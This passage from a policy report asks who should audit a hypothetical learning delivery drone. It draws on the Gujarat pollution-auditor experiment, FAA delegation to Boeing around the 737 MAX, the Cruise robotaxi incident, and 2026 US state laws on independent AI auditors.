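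The study covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
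- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise re-checks at factories under the old system. For suspended particles in smoke, auditors there had reported 93% of factories within the legal limit, including 73% in the band between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The re-checks found 59% over the limit and only 19% in that band. Across all pollutants, auditors reported compliance about 29 percentage points more often than the re-checks did. The researchers picked some of these factories to cover auditors who worked under both systems, so the figure may not be exact for the whole market.

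Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, but auditors still put 39% of factories in the band just under the particle limit, while the re-checks found 14% there.

Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories under the new system. This is the most useful result for anyone choosing a checker, because it suggests that the firms already knew how to report honestly and did so more often once the arrangement changed.

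Factories under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit. Most of the drop was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties may explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A few extreme readings at factories under the old system account for part of the overall difference in pollution, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped.

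The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They also warn that the benefits might fade after two years, for instance if the re-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

### What carries over to software audits

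If the maker of the hypothetical delivery drone can choose its inspector, pay the fee and hire someone else next year, the inspector has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor in Gujarat. An aviation authority could instead assign inspectors from an approved list and pay them from a levy on all manufacturers. It could also work out what an honest audit costs, including replay and simulator time, and treat a much lower fee as a warning sign.

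Re-checks may work better for software updates than for pollution readings. Pollution changes from day to day, so two honest auditors can get different readings at the same chimney, but two inspectors who replay the same log on matching computers and software should get the same coefficients. The second inspector has to use the log rather than the drone because the drone keeps learning. The median re-check in Gujarat took place ten days after the audit, and a drone that carries its learning forward makes 3.6 million updates in that time. If each replay report had a 20% chance of a re-check, an inspector who falsified ten of them would have about an 11% chance of escaping detection.

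The Gujarat approach is less suited to checks of behaviour. Gujarat had a numerical limit for each pollutant, and the re-checkers could take their own samples. The drone's inspector has to rely on data the drone recorded, so custody of the log matters. There is also no agreed figure for how well the drone must cope with winds it hasn't met, so two honest inspectors might simulate different winds and reach different verdicts. A bonus for matching the re-check could then do harm by rewarding inspectors for running the usual tests rather than for finding a fault nobody else was looking for.

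Random assignment also needs a large enough pool of auditors. Forty-two audit firms were active in the first year of the Gujarat study. Far fewer companies are likely to understand learning flight controllers, and each would need time to learn a manufacturer's system. When auditors need that time, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for longer than a year. But an inspector who spends years with one manufacturer may come to share its point of view.

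Enforcement matters too. In the year before the study, the Gujarat regulator had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the factories, so their owners had reason to fear an honest report. If an aviation authority never grounded a fleet over a failed replay, honest inspectors would probably change little.

### When the manufacturer's own staff find compliance

Aviation authorities leave some of the checks on a new aircraft to others. In the United States, Congress requires the FAA to run a programme, Organization Designation Authorization, that delegates some certification work to manufacturers such as Boeing, as Good Morning America explains. Employees of the manufacturer, called authorised representatives, decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of the design comply with the rules.

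The FAA delegates this work because the manufacturer's engineers already know the design and the agency doesn't have enough engineers to repeat their work. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reports that the agency was still struggling with limited engineering resources two years after the second 737 MAX crash. Delegation would be even more tempting for a learning system, since few people outside the manufacturer may understand its update rule. But an authorised representative gets their whole salary from the manufacturer, whereas an auditor in Gujarat could at least have other clients.

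The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 and crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators linked both crashes to flight control software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. The software didn't learn, so every aircraft carried the version that had gone through certification.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found "inherent conflicts of interest" and several cases in which authorised representatives failed to give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer, according to Business Jet Traveler. In some instances, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not report them to the FAA, and the design did not change adequately. The committee also criticised Boeing for withholding information that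 no rule required it to share, and argued for a duty to disclose.

Conflicted employees were only part of the problem. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) also reports the committee's finding that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". Returning every decision to the FAA would therefore not have removed the pressure on the people making it. The aircraft also complied with the rules; the committee's chairman said "it was compliant and not safe". An entirely honest checker could therefore have approved it by comparing it with those rules.

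The House report is a political document written by one party's staff, but the Transportation Department's inspector general reached a similar conclusion about independence in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* (2021). This audit found that Boeing's delegation structure did not ensure adequate independence for the people in it. It also cast doubt on whether the FAA's oversight could identify future high-risk problems there. Shepardson (2021) reports that, according to the audit, the FAA had not fully understood the system behind the crashes.

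Both inquiries began with an aircraft that had crashed, so they can't show how often delegated findings are wrong across the many other aircraft certified this way. A fair test would compare delegated findings with independent re-checks of the same designs, as the researchers did with factories in Gujarat.

Reform began while the 737 MAX was still grounded. In September 2020, the House committee took up the Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act, a bill based on its investigation (*Opening Statements from Chairs DeFazio and Larsen During Full T&I Committee Markup*). The inspector general made 14 recommendations in February 2021. The FAA accepted all of them and said it had already made substantial progress on reforms. The FAA's *Performance and Accountability Report* for 2021 still lists oversight of aircraft certification among the main challenges the department had told it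 to address. The FAA's acceptance of the recommendations also doesn't show that an engineer at Boeing can now report bad news without risking a career.

### A regulator that had to watch the company's video

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a General Motors company that both developed and operated its vehicles. According to Fortune (2024), the taxi ran over the woman and stopped, but its software classified the crash as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her 20 feet and severely injuring her. In early messages to some regulators, Cruise said only that the car had stopped after hitting her.

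Cruise met regulators and city officials the next day. It had a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but accounts differ on how much of it the officials saw. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the video it saw ended before the dragging, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. According to notes on the case by the blogger Luu, Cruise employees said that they had played the full video, although internet problems may have interfered in all but one of the meetings. InsideEVs reports that the California Public Utilities Commission, which also issues permits for driverless cars, said it had received no video.

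Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. By Cruise's own account, the evidence did not establish that anyone intended to mislead regulators in those briefings, but nobody from Cruise had pointed out the dragging aloud.

The regulators therefore depended on Cruise for both the recording and the explanation. They needed their own copy of the video, which they could play to the end without Cruise in the room. A tamper-evident log would not have helped much. Its signed hash could have shown that nobody had edited the video, but the dispute was about whether the officials had seen all of it. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, 22 days after the crash, and the hypothetical drone fleet would make 66,000 flights in that time.

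The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel, the firm that ran the investigation, had both Cruise and its parent company, General Motors, as clients. The firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but left out General Motors' entirely, and covered almost none of the dealings between the two companies. It did criticise Cruise, including for letting executives try to protect the company's reputation when speaking to the media. So a client can commission a review that embarrasses it and still influence, perhaps unintentionally, what the reviewers examine.

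### Five candidates for the job

The table compares five possible checkers for the drone. Its entries are based mostly on reasoning about each checker's position, and on the cases above where they apply.

| Checker | Access | Competence | Incentives | Speed | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete | Best on its own design | Profits from approval | Can build checks into every control cycle | Pays for accidents, but admitting a fault can also be costly |
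| Operator | Has the drones and flight records, but perhaps not the update rule | Good on routes and weather, weaker on learning | Loses money from crashes and from grounded drones | Minutes, between flights | Answers for its own flights |
| Public authority | Can demand it by law | Short of specialists | Has nothing to sell, but faces political and industry pressure | Days to years | Often hard to sue, but answers to politicians |
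| Accredited third party | Whatever the law or contract grants | Can specialise | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Hours to weeks | Can lose its accreditation |
| Accident investigator | Strong after an accident, little before | Good at reconstructing events | Has no stake in the approval | Arrives after the harm | Usually doesn't assign legal blame |

The developer has to do some of the checking because nobody else can put a monitor inside a 20-millisecond control cycle. The developer also sees faults first. The concerns that stayed inside Boeing in 2016 are the best argument against relying on the developer alone. Liability doesn't fully solve this problem, because a company that may have to pay for a crash has a reason to find faults early but also a reason not to write them down.

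The operator has some advantages in checking updates. It can ground a drone at once, it hears from customers when parcels arrive damaged, and if it buys from several manufacturers, it can compare their drones. But it often needs the developer to explain what a change in the coefficients means, and it loses money whenever it grounds a drone. Where one company both builds and operates the fleet, as Cruise did, the operator is no more independent than the developer.

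Only a public authority can refuse or withdraw approval, and the Gujarat results suggest that honest reports have the most effect where the regulator punishes violations. But Gujarat introduced private auditors because its public inspections seemed to be failing, and the FAA had too few engineers, while some of its managers gave way to Boeing. An authority that did every check itself would also have to hire specialists, and manufacturers can probably pay them more.

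Experimental evidence shows that accredited third-party auditors became much more truthful when researchers changed who chose them, who paid them and whether anyone repeated their work. Under the ordinary arrangement, auditors in the same market produced false reports on a large scale, despite certificates, qualifications and limits on repeat business. Accreditation alone is therefore weak evidence of honesty.

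An accident investigator is the most independent of the five because it can blame the developer, the operator and the authority in the same report, but it is the slowest to start. The two 737 MAX crashes came less than five months apart, and the drone fleet would make nearly 400,000 flights in that time. If harmful learning causes only near misses, nobody may call an investigator.

Armed forces can also use military test offices. Such an office typically belongs to the ministry that buys and operates the machine, but reports through a different chain of command from the people managing the purchase. The Trident arrangement, in which one naval laboratory checked another's software, was similar. A military office can test a drone more harshly than a company would choose to, and can see secret data that an outside auditor could not. But its ministry may badly want the machine to pass, and secrecy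 can prevent outsiders from repeating the test. The office's independence would depend on whether the managers of the programme it tests can cut its budget or delay its report.

EASA's 2026 list of questions for authorities and applicants frames the choice as a division of work between what an authority can review directly and what may need independent assessment. For the drone, the authority could directly review the authority limit, which is one number and a simple device that enforces it, and could also replay updates. At six and a half minutes per flight, replaying each day's 3,000 flights would take 325 hours on the credit-card-sized computer from the Caltech drone, so 14 of these computers could keep up, or three for a 20% sample.

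Predicting how the drone will behave in new conditions is better suited to independent assessment, because it requires a trustworthy simulator and people who understand adaptive control. The design of the runtime monitor is also better suited to it. The authority would still have to choose the assessor and repeat some of the work, or it would recreate the old Gujarat system with better-qualified auditors. EASA also asks who remains responsible for a decision when the automation is advanced. Hiring an assessor doesn't answer that question, which the authority should settle before the first flight.

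### Auditors in the laws of 2026

Several American states have begun to write rules for independent auditors of AI, though these rules were not written for drones. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315) applies to general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. From 2028, developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the Act's safety framework and transparency requirements. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the comparable California and New York laws have no such requirement.

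The Act defines independence mainly in financial terms. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence and must describe its methods and any conflicts of interest. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has much the same reason to be lenient as one in Gujarat under the old system. The audit provisions also don't require anyone to repeat the auditor's work.

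The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect trade secrets, but they would make it hard for a second auditor to check the first one's work unless the developer also gave the second one access.

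Other proposals would give the government a more active role in selecting auditors. DLA Piper (2026) describes a discussion draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act". Under the draft, the federal government would license and oversee independent verification organisations, which large developers would hire. Virginia has ordered a study of whether a similar scheme is feasible.

California has since enacted two laws on the subject. CIO Dive reports that Senate Bill 813 sets out how third-party organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and that Assembly Bill 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The governor's office calls these the country's first standards for independent AI audits, according to Ramos. CalMatters' page for the registry bill shows that, as the bill stood in June 2026, the state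 had until January 2029 to set up the registry. An analysis for the California Assembly, written before Senate Bill 813 became law, describes a commission that would publish assessment standards and set procedures for suspending auditors or ending their registration.

The threat of suspension would give auditors a reason to avoid false reports, as decertification could in Gujarat, but only if someone repeats enough audits to find the false ones. A registry also doesn't require anyone to hire the auditors on it. The 2025 version of the California Assembly's registry bill defined a "covered audit" as one that a state statute already requires from an independent third party. Under that definition, the drone's manufacturer would need a registered auditor only if another law required an independent audit of the drone's learning.
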